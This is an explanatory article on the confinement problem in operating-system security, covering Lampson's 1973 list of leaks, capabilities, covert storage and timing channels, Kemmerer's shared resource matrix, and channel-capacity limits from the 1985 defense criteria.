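# The confinement problem and capability-based solutions to it

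## A borrowed program and the data it is given

The confinement problem is how to run an untrusted program on confidential data without letting the program pass that data to anyone else. Butler Lampson named the problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). He wanted to constrain a running program so that it could not transmit information to any program except its caller.

For example, a vendor might sell a program that calculates a customer's tax from a file of income records. The program has to read the records, and the customer fears that it will send a copy to the vendor. Myers and Liskov use almost the same case in *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model* (2000). Their taxpayer, Bob, trusts the spreadsheet that holds his figures but not WebTax, the program he wants to use to complete his tax form.

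Something close to this has happened. The Markup's *Tax Filing Websites Have Been Sending Users' Financial Information to Facebook* (2022) reported that H&R Block, TaxAct and TaxSlayer had put the Meta Pixel, a piece of tracking code, on their tax filing sites. It found that TaxAct's pages sent Facebook each filer's income, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars, and refund, rounded to the nearest hundred. A statement from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, *In New Report, Senators Warren, Wyden, Lawmakers Reveal Massive, Likely Illegal Breach* (2023), put the number of taxpayers affected in the millions. This case differs from the confinement problem because the filers typed their figures into the vendor's own website, so the vendor already had the data and the leak was to a third party. In the confinement problem, the program is brought to the data and runs on a machine that the vendor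 does not control.

### Wrong answers and leaks

Lampson had in mind a time-shared computer, one large machine that many people use at once from terminals. The one he described in 1969 was to serve up to 500 users. People kept their files on such a machine, and Lampson expected them to sell each other programs on it. In Lampson's *Dynamic protection structures* (1969), a user who needs to analyse a circuit buys the use of an analysis program from a competitor who uses the same machine. The seller could learn a good deal from the circuit data about what the buyer is developing. Lampson's *Protection* (1971) adds the more ordinary example of a compiler whose owner charges by the number of statements compiled.

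By 1973 Lampson called the program that supplies the data the "customer" and the untrusted program that processes it the "service". He also used "customer" for the person behind the program. He assumed that the computer could already stop the service from reading anything the customer had not granted it access to. The service could still harm the customer by failing to do what its seller advertised, or by leaking the input data to its owner.

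Lampson saw no general technical remedy for wrong answers short of certifying the program, but a customer who receives one can produce it when claiming restitution. If the tax calculator gets the tax wrong, any accountant can find the mistake on the return. A leak generally leaves no such trace, because the return can be entirely correct while the vendor keeps a copy of the income records. Lampson does not quite say that leaks are worse, but his argument suggests it, since lawsuits and refunds only work once somebody has noticed the problem. He also thought technical means were more likely to prevent leaks than wrong answers.

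The tax websites support his point about noticing, since nothing on a finished return would have alerted a filer. The Markup discovered the sharing through a browser extension that volunteers had installed, which gave it a copy of everything the pixel sent to Meta. Its reporters then confirmed the sharing by opening their own accounts and watching the network traffic. Ramsey Solutions, which ran one of the affected sites, said it had not known either. TaxAct and H&R Block did ask users whether they agreed to share their tax information, but in The Markup's tests the data went to Facebook whichever way the user answered. Connecticut's attorney general later settled with TaxAct for $275,000, according to the Greenwich Free Press in *AG Tong Announces $275K Settlement with TaxAct over Improper Sharing*. According to the lawmakers, these companies had installed the code without fully understanding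 what it would send, and a vendor who meant to steal the data would presumably try harder to hide it.

### What access control and sandboxes leave open

Access control, the standard way to protect confidential data, decides who may open a file. It does not help here, because the tax calculator must be able to open the file. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, write that access control restricts the release of information but not its propagation. They also point out that to keep the income records secret by access control alone, the customer would have to grant access only to programs that will not leak them, and access control cannot identify those programs. Bob could try reading the WebTax code line by line to check for leaks, but Myers and Liskov call this difficult, and a vendor with trade secrets would not give him the code.

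A sandbox is a set of restrictions on a program, and many sandboxes exist mainly to protect the computer that runs it. A well-known example is the sandbox for Java applets, small programs that a browser downloaded along with a web page. According to *Overview of Applets*, a guide for programmers, an applet from the network could not ordinarily read or write files on the user's machine, could not start other programs there, and could make no network connections except to the host it came from. These rules work well against a program that tries to wipe the user's disk. But if the tax calculator were an applet, the only machine on the network it could contact would be the vendor's, which is the one that should not receive the customer's income. Myers (1999), in *Mostly-Static Decentralized Information Flow Control*, complained that Java's security mechanisms ruled out many useful applications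 and still let a malicious applet leak private data.

Forbidding that last connection as well would start to turn the sandbox into a confinement mechanism. The two aims still differ, because a Java-style sandbox keeps the program from harming the host, and it can do that perfectly while the program sends the customer's income figures over the network.

Confinement is also supposed to work on any program. Lampson meant that no program can leak data once confined, not that every program that normally runs will still run. For example, a tax calculator that has to contact its vendor before doing any calculations may fail when confined.

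### The vendor's side of the bargain

The vendor, in turn, worries that the customer may copy the program. In Lampson's circuit example, the seller insists that the buyer must not be able to read the analysis program while it executes. Lampson calls this relationship mutual suspicion. In his 1969 design, the system installed the program in its own compartment and gave the buyer only a gate, a protected entry point that let the buyer call the program but not read it.

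The same design let the program reach its owner's files to fetch data it needed and to collect statistics and accounting information. Those purposes are innocent, but a program that can write to its owner's files can also write the customer's circuit there. Four years later, this was one of the first entries on Lampson's list of leaks. The two worries conflict because a vendor has honest reasons to want a way for the program to send information back, and the customer wants no such channel to exist.

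In Myers and Liskov's version, the firm behind WebTax has a proprietary database, which perhaps includes secret methods for minimizing tax. Bob learns a little about the database from each form he gets back, and with enough requests he might learn a lot. Myers and Liskov point out that this is no practical problem if the firm can charge more per form than the information in it is worth to him. But no fee helps if WebTax runs on a computer that Bob completely controls, because then he can take the database. Both parties therefore need a machine that neither can subvert. Lampson's 1973 paper mentions the vendor's worry but does not pursue it.

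### What has to be trusted

A process is a running program, together with its memory and the records the system keeps about it. Two people running the tax calculator at once have two processes. The kernel is the core of the operating system, the part that runs with the full powers of the hardware. Lampson, whose papers call the kernel the supervisor, describes a division between "supervisor" and "user" states that was already common in 1971. Only a program in supervisor state can operate the input and output devices, set the registers that protect memory, or halt the machine. The tax calculator runs in user state, so it has to ask the kernel to open a file or send a message. This makes the kernel the natural place to confine it.

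The customer is then relying on more than the kernel. The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security property to hold. Myers and Liskov list its usual members as hardware that nobody has subverted, a trustworthy operating system and a reliable way of checking who users are. They add that with conventional security, every program belongs to the trusted computing base for confidentiality, because access control is the only thing enforcing it. So on an ordinary computer, the customer's privacy depends on the tax calculator not leaking the data. Confinement can be described as an attempt to remove the calculator from the trusted computing base.

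### Capabilities and authority

In *Paradigm Regained* (2003), Miller and Shapiro illustrate successful confinement with a calculator bought, before wireless, from a manufacturer you didn't trust. You might doubt its arithmetic, but you could enter your finances without fear because you could see that no wires came out of the box. A shared computer has no such wires to check inside it, so Miller and Shapiro look for capabilities instead.

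A capability is an unforgeable reference that names an object, such as a file or another process, and gives its holder the right to use it. In Lampson's 1969 account, programs can move capabilities around but cannot alter or forge them, so possession is enough to show the right of access. An access control list instead belongs to the file and records who may open it, so a program that wants the file has to show that it acts for someone on the list.

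File descriptors in Unix, the family of operating systems that includes Linux, closely resemble capabilities. When a process opens a file, the kernel records the open file in a table it keeps for that process and returns a small number, such as 3, which the process uses to read the file. If another process uses the number 3, the kernel looks it up in that process's own table, so a process cannot reach another's open files by guessing numbers.

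Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands for copying a file:

- `cp foo.txt bar.txt` passes the copying program two names. The program has to open the files itself, and so it must run with the power to open any file the user might have named.
- `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` has the same effect, but here the shell, the program that interprets the user's commands, opens both files first and passes `cat` two descriptors. `cat` needs nothing else.

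A customer could start the tax calculator in the second way, with one descriptor for reading the income records and one for writing the result. But an ordinary Unix system also gives the calculator all the user's other powers. Watson, Anderson and colleagues, in *Capsicum*, call this implicit access by its usual name, ambient authority. They also don't consider file descriptors pure capabilities, because a process with a read-only descriptor can still change the file's access permissions. Their system, Capsicum, addresses both problems in FreeBSD, a version of Unix. It wraps a descriptor in a mask of about 60 possible rights, and it adds a "capability mode". A process that enters this mode cannot leave it and can no longer open files by looking up names in the system-wide file tree.

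The calculator may be able to do more than its own capabilities directly allow, because other programs may act for it. Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission, which covers only what a program may do to the objects it can access directly, from authority, which covers everything it can bring about, directly or through other programs. In their example, Bob has no permission to read the password file, but Alice does and sends him copies, so Bob has the authority to read it. The tax calculator could be in the same position if the customer gives it no network connection but lets it send error messages to a logging program that forwards its logs to the vendor. The calculator would then have the authority to leak data even though it has no permission to use the network.

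### Overt and covert channels

Files, messages and network connections are overt channels, which the system provides for carrying data. A program uses them by exercising capabilities, so whoever controls the capabilities controls the channels. A covert channel carries data through something not meant to carry it. Lampson's example is a program's effect on system load. Suppose the calculator cannot write a file or send a message, but it computes heavily for a minute if the customer earned more than $100,000 and sits idle otherwise. A second program from the vendor, running on the same machine, slows down in the first case but not in the second. The vendor has then received one bit of the income records without the use of a capability.

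Authors differ on which channels count as covert and whether to address them. Lampson classes the bill for a service as a legitimate channel rather than a covert one because the service's owner must get a copy, though the service can hide data in the amount. Sabelfeld and Myers call a channel covert if it exploits a mechanism whose primary purpose is not to transfer information. Their list includes whether a program finishes and how much power the computer draws. Miller and Shapiro leave covert channels out of their analysis and claim only overt confinement.

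Which covert channels matter depends on what the vendor can observe. Sabelfeld and Myers give the example of a smart card, which must draw its power from the terminal that reads it, so an untrusted terminal can measure the current while the card computes. The boxed calculator has the same weakness if it runs off a socket that the manufacturer can meter, but not if it runs on its own battery.

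## Lampson's list of leaks and his rules for blocking them

Lampson's three-page 1973 note lists seven ways for a service to leak its customer's data, numbered 0 to 6, and then proposes rules for blocking them. In each case the tax calculator runs on a time-shared machine that the vendor also uses.

### Memory, files and messages

Leak 0 requires only memory that lasts between calls. The calculator keeps the customer's income records in its own variables after finishing the return, and gives them to the vendor the next time the vendor calls it. Rotenberg's MIT doctoral thesis on the same kind of problem, *Making Computers Keep Secrets* (1973), points out that a program's author could add an entry point for this purpose that customers don't know about.

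In leak 1, the calculator writes the records to a permanent file in the vendor's directory, and the vendor picks them up when convenient. Leak 2 uses a temporary file. Lampson thinks forbidding temporary files would be unreasonable, since programs need scratch space. But the calculator could give the vendor access to its temporary file, and the vendor could check for the file often enough to read it before the calculator finishes and the file disappears. In leak 3, the calculator sends a message to one of the vendor's processes.

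Leaks 1 to 3 use overt channels, so a customer who controls the calculator's capabilities can close them. Leaks 4 to 6 are harder to close because they exploit the calculator's legitimate activities, such as charging for its work, reading tax tables and using the processor.

### The bill

Leak 4 is data hidden in the amount of the bill. If the bill can be any whole number of cents from zero to $10.23, it has 1,024 possible amounts and can carry ten bits. From ten bits, the vendor could learn the customer's income to the nearest thousand dollars, for any income up to about a million. Lampson thinks that restricting the form of bills can cut this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but that eliminating it takes further measures. If the vendor pays for the computing time, the calculator can also encode data in how long it runs. Having the customer pay for the time prevents this.

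Rotenberg, who finished his thesis a few months before the note appeared, worked out the billing problem in more detail. He ranks five methods by how much they can carry:

- The program writes whatever it likes on the invoice, and both parties get a copy.
- The program picks from a short list of agreed item codes, each with a fixed price. With four codes, each item carries two bits, so an invoice with five items could carry the same ten bits as before.
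- The system, not the program, counts the calls made in a month, and the vendor charges by that number.
- The system reports only an approximate count, so that "3 dozen" could mean anything from 36 to 47 calls.
- The vendor charges a flat monthly fee, and the bill carries nothing.

A flat fee, which looks like the obvious answer, lets a customer pay once and rent the program out to everyone else. Rotenberg thinks this is worst when the program keeps no data between calls, because the customer can then share it without sharing private data. He concludes that the vendor of such a program could not accept a flat fee. This is awkward for Lampson, whose rules begin by requiring that kind of program.

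### Sending a bit with file locks

Leak 5 is the most surprising one. Lampson credits it, along with leak 6, to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories.

Some systems lock a file for as long as a program has it open, because a program that reads a file while another is writing it might get half of the old version and half of the new one. Suppose the calculator is allowed to read three tax tables and the vendor is allowed to update them. The calculator cannot change the tables, but it can open a table or leave it closed, and the vendor's program can find out which by trying to open the same table.

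Each file therefore works as a one-bit variable. A program sets the variable to true by opening the file and to false by closing it. The other program tests the variable by trying to open the file. The variable is true if the attempt fails and false if it succeeds, in which case the program immediately closes the file again.

Lampson calls the three files `data`, `sendclock` and `receiveclock`. The first holds the bit. The other two let the programs take turns, which they need to do because neither has any control over how fast the other runs. Without them, the vendor's program could not tell one long 1 from two short ones. Say that a 1 means the customer earned more than $100,000, and that all three files start out closed. The calculator sends a 1 like this:

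| Step | Program | What it does | `data` | `sendclock` | `receiveclock` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calculator | Opens `data`, then opens `sendclock` to signal that a bit is ready | open | open | closed |
| 2 | Vendor's program | Fails to open `sendclock`, so it tests `data`; fails to open that too, so it records a 1; opens `receiveclock` to acknowledge | open | open | open |
| 3 | Calculator | Fails to open `receiveclock`, so the bit has arrived; closes `sendclock` | open | closed | open |
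| 4 | Vendor's program | Finds that it can open `sendclock`, and closes it again; closes `receiveclock` | open | closed | closed |
| 5 | Calculator | Finds that it can open `receiveclock`, and closes it again; the round is over | open | closed | closed |

To send a 0, the calculator leaves `data` closed in step 1, and the vendor's program finds in step 2 that it can open the file. Ten rounds would carry the income to the nearest thousand dollars. (If the calculator follows Lampson's procedures to the letter, it must close `data` before it sends another 1. His routine for setting a variable to true keeps trying until the file opens, and it would try forever on a file that the calculator itself already had open.)

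Neither program has written to a file, and the calculator has used only its permission to read. Rotenberg had also considered locks, but he argued that a properly constrained service could not signal with one, because setting a lock means writing to it and no outside program could see anything such a service wrote. That argument fails on a system with Fraser's kind of lock, where the kernel sets the lock for a program that has only asked to read.

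### System load

Leak 6 is the one from the previous section, in which the calculator is either busy or idle and another program detects the difference. Lampson mentions that the calculator can do this by varying its ratio of computing to input and output, or by varying its paging rate. Paging means moving fixed-size blocks of memory, called pages, between main memory and the disk. A program has to wait when it needs a page that is not in main memory.

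Other people's programs also affect the load, so this channel is noisy. Lampson says noise does not close it, because information theory provides codes that get a message through however small the effect is, as long as it isn't zero. The simplest such code repeats each bit, which makes the channel much slower. If the vendor's program reads each signal correctly only 60% of the time, the calculator can send every bit 101 times and the vendor can take the majority, which will be right about 98% of the time.

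T. H. Van Vleck recalls on the Multicians website that around 1976 he told Bob Mullen, a colleague at Honeywell, that such channels were too slow and noisy to matter on Multics, a large time-sharing system. A few days later Mullen showed him two processes. When Van Vleck typed a phrase into one, the other printed it a few seconds later. The sending process either read certain pages of a public library file or left them alone, and the receiving process timed its own reads of the same pages to see whether they were already in memory. The processes ran on a busy machine at MIT under average load, and the only sign of noise was an occasional X in place of a letter.

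### Storage, legitimate and covert channels

Lampson sorts the leaks into three classes. Storage channels use anything the kernel maintains that the service can write and an unconfined program can read, immediately or later. Legitimate channels are those the service is supposed to use, such as the bill. Covert channels are "those not intended for information transfer at all", such as the service's effect on system load.

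Lampson puts every leak except 4 and 6 in the storage class, including the file lock. This is a little odd, because file locks weren't designed to carry messages, and the lock would be a covert channel by the definition used elsewhere in this account. Lampson seems to be thinking about the remedy. The kernel stores the lock's state, so it can stop one program from seeing what another has done to the lock. Later authors drew the line differently. For example, Loepere (1984) calls the file lock a "storage covert channel" in *Covert Channel Analysis*, a working paper for the Multics project.

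### Memorylessness, isolation and transitivity

Lampson's first requirement is that a confined program be memoryless, meaning that it keeps no information within itself from one call to the next. This blocks leak 0. He says most systems make this requirement quite easy to enforce. In the programming language ALGOL, for example, a procedure is memoryless if it uses no global variables and no "own" variables, which keep their values between calls.

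Fenton (1974) disagrees in *Memoryless Subsystems*, calling such systems "difficult to implement". Part of the disagreement is over the word "memoryless", which Fenton uses for a system that cannot communicate any unauthorised information about its input to the outside world. That is most of what Lampson wants from all his rules together.

Even where the requirement is easy to enforce, it inconveniences the customer, who has to supply last year's return again because the calculator can't remember it. It also isn't clear that the requirement is necessary. Lampson promises necessary conditions in his abstract, but in the note he argues only that his rules are sufficient. Rotenberg's design lets a service remember things for its customer in memory that no outside program can read, and it prevents leak 0 by letting only that customer call the service from outside. KeyKOS, a later operating system,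 also doesn't require services to be memoryless.

Total isolation is enough to confine a memoryless program. Under this rule, the program may not call any other program, and Lampson counts any transfer of control that the program causes as a call. The calculator then cannot write a file, send a message or open a tax table. But Lampson calls the rule "quite impractical" because it forbids even calls to the kernel. A program makes some of these calls without requesting anything, for example when it needs a page that is on the disk or when its turn on the processor runs out.

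Transitivity, the workable version, lets a confined program call another program if the customer trusts that program or the system confines it too. This is possible because Lampson treats confinement as something the system imposes on a program while it runs, so the same program can run confined for one caller and unconfined for another. For example, the calculator might use a separate program to convert foreign income into dollars. The customer doesn't have to inspect the converter as long as the system confines it along with the calculator.

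Rotenberg proves something very similar by induction. He considers a closed group of programs that can call only one another and the operating system. Only the customer can call into the group, and no outside program can read what its members write. If a member calls no other member, data can leave it only when it returns to its caller, which is either another member or the customer. The same is true of a member that calls others, provided those calls let nothing out of the group. Repeating this step covers every call, however deeply nested, so whatever leaves the group goes to the customer.

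The proof sets billing aside and assumes that the operating system does not leak. Rotenberg says that the result "depends crucially" on this assumption. Lampson's customer also has to trust the kernel, because the system cannot confine it. By "trusted" Lampson means that the customer believes the kernel will not leak the data or help a confined program leak it. Leaks 5 and 6 show how hard it is to write a kernel that deserves this trust, and the remaining rules are about how to do it.

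### Masking and enforcement

Lampson thinks fairly straightforward techniques can block storage channels. To close the file-lock leak, the kernel can copy a tax table when the vendor tries to write to it while the calculator is reading. The calculator continues with the copy, and the vendor's write succeeds without revealing that anyone had the file open. Copying takes time and disk space, though, so a kernel that did it carelessly might give the vendor something new to measure. Lampson says the main difficulty is finding all the kinds of storage that the kernel maintains, but he doesn't discuss storage channels further.

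Lampson proposes masking for legitimate and covert channels, which means that the caller decides everything the confined program puts into them.

For the bill, this means customers set their own price. Lampson admits this sounds absurd, but he points out that companies already buy things this way. A buyer looks up the price, writes it on a purchase order and sends the order to the seller, who can accept or refuse it. The tax vendor could publish a price of, say, $20 plus $5 for each employer. A customer with two employers would work out a bill of $30 and submit it with the call, and the calculator would accept or reject the job. The vendor still learns from the bill how many employers the customer had, but the customer knows this and has agreed to it. Lampson adds that a trusted intermediary could do the arithmetic automatically.

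The comparison works well as long as the calculator accepts or rejects the order before it reads the income records, a condition Lampson does not mention. Otherwise the calculator could reject every customer who earned more than $100,000, and the vendor would learn one bit from whether a payment arrived.

For covert channels, the customer might specify that the run will use one minute of processor time and read the disk 500 times. The specification alone doesn't guarantee this, so Lampson adds the rule of enforcement, which requires the kernel to make the program's behaviour match the specification. If the calculator would finish early, the kernel has to slow it down. If the calculator reads the disk only 300 times, the kernel has to add 200 pointless reads. The kernel also has to control the pattern of activity within the minute, since a calculator that met the totals could still signal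 by working in bursts.

Lampson calls this "conceptually straightforward" but concedes that it may greatly reduce efficiency. On Multics, by Van Vleck's account, closing Mullen's channel would require the system to do extra bookkeeping and read pages it didn't need. Closing the similar channel through the processor would require it to reserve time slots in advance and leave the processor idle whenever a slot's owner had no work, although time-sharing was meant to eliminate idle time. *A Comment on the Confinement Problem* (Lipner, 1975) examines both kinds of remedy. Hook's lecture slides, *Confinement* (2007), quote Lipner's conclusion that closing the storage and legitimate channels adds little overhead, while closing the covert channel imposes a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty".

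### How much depends on the list being complete

Lampson says that a trustworthy kernel must block every channel, and that this requires a list of them all. He doubts there is a rigorous way to make one for even a moderately complex system. He chose his examples to cover every possibility he could think of, and he treats them as a complete list for the sake of a "plausibility argument".

Some of Lampson's rules would still work even if his list of leaks were incomplete. Total isolation forbids every transfer of control, whether or not anyone has thought of a way to abuse it. Transitivity would also still work, provided that the trusted programs deserve the trust.

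The argument that a kernel can deserve trust is much more open to objection. Lampson's three classes of channel come from his examples, so they may not cover every channel. The kernel can protect only the kinds of storage that its designers have identified. Lampson says that masking is sufficient to block all legitimate and covert channels, but a customer can't specify the input to a channel that nobody has noticed, so the kernel has no specification to enforce for it.

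Leaks missing from the list are easy to find. Loepere describes one in which the calculator either takes the last free space on a shared disk or leaves it, and the vendor's program tries to allocate some to see whether any remains. Lampson's scheme can handle this leak. The kernel keeps track of free space, so the leak fits his storage class, and the kernel can close it by giving each program a fixed allowance. Still, the example shows that a kernel could block all seven of the original leaks and fail to confine a program.

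Rotenberg gives an example that is harder to fit into Lampson's list. Spies offer a program that prepares tax returns, and they want to know which of its users own stock in a certain company, so the program puts a mistake into the return of every user who does. Rotenberg assumes that the tax authority publishes a list of people who filed incorrect returns, so the spies only have to compare that list with their list of users. The program calls no other programs, keeps no data between calls, and gives its output only to its caller. It is confined by Lampson's definition, because the customer sends the return to the tax authority. The example also blurs Lampson's distinction between wrong answers and leaks, since here the wrong answer is the leak. Rotenberg suggests running a second program to check results for hidden data, but doubts that any single method would work in all cases.

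Van Vleck concluded from Mullen's demonstration that any resource that processes share dynamically is a channel, and that a channel exists wherever one process gets a different result because of something another did. As a replacement for the list, this principle covers the file lock, the full disk and the system load, but it is more useful as a warning than as a method, because somebody still has to find everything that the processes share. Lampson later summarized the problem in *Perspectives on security* (Lampson, 2015) as "Abstractions don't keep secrets". A file is one such abstraction. Under the calculator's permissions, reading a file counts as changing nothing, but the kernel has to set a lock to make the reading safe, and the vendor can detect the lock.

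### Accepting a limited leak

Lampson also offers an alternative that uses fewer resources, for customers who can accept some leakage. The system leaves the covert channels open but limits their capacity, the amount of data they can carry in a given time.

How much a limit on the leak rate helps depends on what the customer wants to hide. Suppose the kernel holds the total leak to one bit per second. An income file of 100 kilobytes contains 800,000 bits, so the calculator would need more than nine days to send all of it, and the customer would notice such a long run. But the calculator could send the customer's income to the nearest thousand dollars in only ten seconds. If the kernel also stopped every run after five seconds, the calculator could still send five bits, enough to place the customer in one of 32 income bands.

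## Finding, measuring and slowing covert channels

A kernel can limit a covert channel to one bit per second only if its designers have found and measured the channel. In the two decades after Lampson's note, engineers working mostly on military systems developed methods for doing both and revised his classification of channels.

### Storage channels and timing channels

Richard Kemmerer, who in 1983 published a method for finding channels, classified them by what carries the data. As *The Confinement Problem* (Crowell, Ng and colleagues, 2013) describes his scheme, a channel is overt if it stores information in a data object, such as a file or a buffer, and covert if it uses anything else, such as a file lock or a flag that marks a device as busy. Covert channels then divide into storage channels and timing channels.

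The US Defense Department used the same two kinds in *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a chapter of its 1985 criteria for evaluating secure computers. In a storage channel, one process writes to a storage location, directly or indirectly, and another reads it. In a timing channel, one process varies its use of the system, and another detects the change in response time. Under these definitions, system load is a timing channel and Fraser's file lock is a covert storage channel. Lampson had called the file lock a storage channel, but not a covert one.

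Wray (1992) objected that many channels have aspects of both storage and timing channels, and the file lock can illustrate his point. Lampson's version needs three files, two of which, `sendclock` and `receiveclock`, only let the programs take turns. If both programs can read a clock, they no longer need those two. The calculator can open or close `data` at the start of each second, and the vendor's program can test it half a second later. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, counts a storage channel as a timing channel once a clock replaces the variables used for taking turns. The lock therefore becomes a timing channel, although the calculator still signals by opening or closing the same file.

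Conversely, a channel that looks like a timing channel may work without a clock. Suppose a disk serves whichever request lies nearest its arm. The calculator reads something at one end of the disk or the other and leaves the arm there. The vendor's program then requests a record near each end and checks which arrives first. The calculator has influenced only how long each request takes, but the vendor's program can read the signal from the order in which the records arrive.

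Gligor concedes that storage and timing channels are not fundamentally different in theory, and keeps the two names only to match the government's criteria. The names are still useful because the two kinds of channel are usually remedied in different ways.

### Labels and virtual clocks

Lipner, then at the MITRE Corporation, proposed a remedy for each kind in 1975. The easier one, for storage channels, was to label data as military systems label secret files. Suppose the customer's records are labeled "private" and the tax tables "public". A private program may read public files but may not write to them, and a public program may not read private files. Security engineers call the rule against writing to a lower label the *-property, or star property. The calculator runs as private, so it can read the tax tables and write the return, but it cannot leave a copy of the income records where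 the vendor's public program could read it.

The hard part is labelling everything. The lock on a public tax table is also public storage, and the calculator changes it by opening the table. A kernel that applied the *-property to locks would have to forbid the change or hide the lock, perhaps by copying the table as Lampson suggested. The Purdue University lecture *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels* reports Lipner's view that identifying all such objects is difficult but possible.

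Lipner himself overlooked a channel in another rule, the "high water mark", which he thought would also close storage channels. This rule gives each new file the highest label that its creator has read so far. Saltzer (1975), in *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem*, pointed out that the rule can open a new channel. If public programs can detect that a private file exists, the calculator can send ten bits to the vendor's program by creating from 0 to 1,023 private files for it to count. Saltzer thought that the *-property avoided this problem and proposed renaming it the "confinement property".

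Labels don't stop timing channels, because a program needs no permission to notice time passing. According to lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, Lipner described two ways a program can do this, by reading the system clock or by counting the instructions it has executed. He proposed giving each program a virtual clock that depends only on that program's own activity. If the vendor's program executes a million instructions, its clock should show the same time afterwards whether the calculator was busy or idle.

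However, the vendor could sit at a terminal and time the program's replies with a watch, without using the computer's clock. To hide the calculator's activity, the machine would have to delay every reply until the time it would have arrived with the calculator at its busiest. A shared computer that always runs at its worst-case speed loses much of the benefit of sharing, which explains the heavy penalty in Lipner's conclusion. According to Purdue University, he suspected that these channels might be impossible to close where programs share physical resources.

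### The shared resource matrix

Neither remedy helps with a channel that nobody has found. Loepere says the search on Multics started with a meeting of several people who knew the system's internals. Each proposed ways to misuse a mechanism, and the others bluntly criticized them. The ideas that survived went on a list for testing.

Kemmerer's shared resource matrix is more systematic. It has four steps:

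1. List the attributes of every resource that programs share. A file has contents, but it also has a length, a lock and perhaps a time of last use.
2. Draw a table with a row for each attribute and a column for each operation that the kernel offers. Write R where the operation reads the attribute and M where it modifies it.
3. Close the table transitively. If an operation reads attribute A, and the kernel sets A according to the value of attribute B, then the operation also reads B indirectly. Add an R in B's row, and repeat until there is nothing to add.
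4. Test each row that contains both an R and an M. The row is harmless if the two programs already have a legal channel in that direction, if the sender and receiver are the same program, or if the receiver can learn nothing useful. Otherwise it is a potential channel, and the analyst tries to work out how a program could use it.

Suppose the tax calculator runs on a kernel with five operations. The kernel logs every refused attempt to open a file, and any program can read the log with `report`.

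| Attribute | `open` | `close` | `read` | `write` | `report` | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of the tax table | | | R | M | | Legal: the vendor writes and the calculator reads |
| Lock on the tax table | R, M | M | | | (R) | Potential channel |
| Log of refused attempts | M | | | | R | Potential channel |
| Contents of the calculator's scratch file | | | R | M | | Same program at both ends |

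The R in brackets comes from the third step. `report` reads the log, and `open` adds to the log when it finds the table locked, so `report` indirectly reads the lock. If the designers try to close Fraser's channel by no longer letting the vendor's program open the table, the vendor could still learn from the log that some other program had tried to open it and failed. The log is also a separate channel, because the calculator can add an entry at any time by trying to open a table that it already has open.

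The analyst also looks for a clock that both programs can consult and a way for the sender to vary when the attribute changes, in order to find timing channels. Wray thought the matrix could find every channel with storage characteristics. He offered a second method for channels with timing characteristics and argued that the two methods together could cover a whole system.

In practice, the result depends on how well the analyst knows the operations. Gligor compared a matrix drawn from the reference manuals of Xenix, a version of Unix, with an automated analysis of the source code of Secure Xenix. The comparison covered three file-system variables, and the manuals omitted about half of the relevant operations for one of them and a third for another.

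Tools that trace how information flows through a formal specification tend to raise false alarms. On SCOMP, a secure system from Honeywell, one tool flagged 68 flows that it could not prove legal. Only 14 of them caused covert channels, and an analyst has to weed out the rest. A more careful analysis of the Secure Xenix source code avoided many false alarms, but it was done by hand and took two programmer-years.

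### How fast a channel can leak

A channel's capacity is the highest rate at which it can carry data without error. If the channel has no noise, an engineer can estimate its capacity by timing the operations involved. Gligor gives figures for Secure Xenix on an IBM PS/2. One channel uses a table of file records that all programs share. The sender either fills the table or leaves a slot free, and the receiver finds out which by trying to open a file. On average, the sender needs 3.05 milliseconds per bit and the receiver needs 12.1. The processor also switches between the two programs twice per bit, which takes 3 milliseconds each time. The total is 21.15 milliseconds per bit, or about 47 bits per second.

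A second channel on the same machine depends on whether a directory is empty, which the receiver tests by trying to delete it. A failed deletion takes about three seconds, so this channel carries only 0.512 bits per second. A tax record of 1,000 bits would take 21 seconds through the first channel and 33 minutes through the second.

Noise lowers the capacity, and Claude Shannon's information theory gives the amount. Suppose the calculator sends r signals per second, each a 0 or a 1, and the vendor's program misreads each one with probability p, independently of the others. The capacity in bits per second is

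C = r × (1 − H(p)), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H(p) is the share of each signal that the noise uses up. It is 0 when the receiver never errs. It reaches 1 when p is one half, because the receiver could then do as well by tossing a coin. At one signal per second:

- If the vendor's program misreads 10% of signals, H is 0.469 and the capacity is 0.531 bits per second. The 1,000-bit record takes about 31 minutes.
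- If it misreads 40%, H is 0.971 and the capacity is 0.029 bits per second. The record takes about nine and a half hours.

In the second case, the calculator sent every bit 101 times and the vendor took the majority. Sending the record this way would take 28 hours and still leave about 20 of the 1,000 bits wrong. According to Shannon's theory, a better code could use about 35 signals per bit and make errors as rare as the vendor likes. The formula also confirms Lampson's remark that noise alone does not close a channel, since the capacity is above zero whenever p differs from one half.

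Real covert channels are often less symmetrical. Moskowitz, Greenwald and Kang (1996), in *An Analysis of the Timed Z-channel*, studied channels in which noise affects only one of the two signals and the signals may take different amounts of time. System load can behave this way, because a busy calculator always slows the machine, but another program may also slow it while the calculator is idle. For such channels, the symmetric formula is only a rough guide.

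Gligor leaves noise out when estimating a channel's maximum rate because noise depends on what else is running. Other programs can reduce a channel's rate by up to about 75%, but a vendor can wait until few of them are running.

### The 1985 thresholds and the short secret

The 1985 criteria graded secure systems in classes. From class B2 upwards, a developer had to search for covert storage channels and determine the maximum rate of each. Class B3 extended the search to timing channels, and class A1 required formal methods. *A Guideline on Covert Channels* suggests how to judge the rates:

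- More than 100 bits per second is "high". Many terminals ran at about this speed, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak data as fast as a common device could print it.
- Less than 1 bit per second is acceptable in most application environments.
- Where a channel may exceed one bit in ten seconds, the system should be able to audit its use wherever possible, meaning that it can record events that might be signals.

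*Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* (Proctor and Neumann, 1992) describes one bit per second as the limit for storage channels in the design of a B2 system. The original guideline in the Orange Book is less strict, acknowledging that removing every faster channel may be impractical and recommending auditing as a fallback.

The Multics team, which was seeking a B2 rating, grouped covert channels into four bands by bandwidth. They had to remove or slow any channel above 100 bits per second. They could instead audit channels between 10 and 100 bits per second, and could simply describe those between 1 and 10 in the security administrator's manual. They could ignore channels below 1 bit per second.

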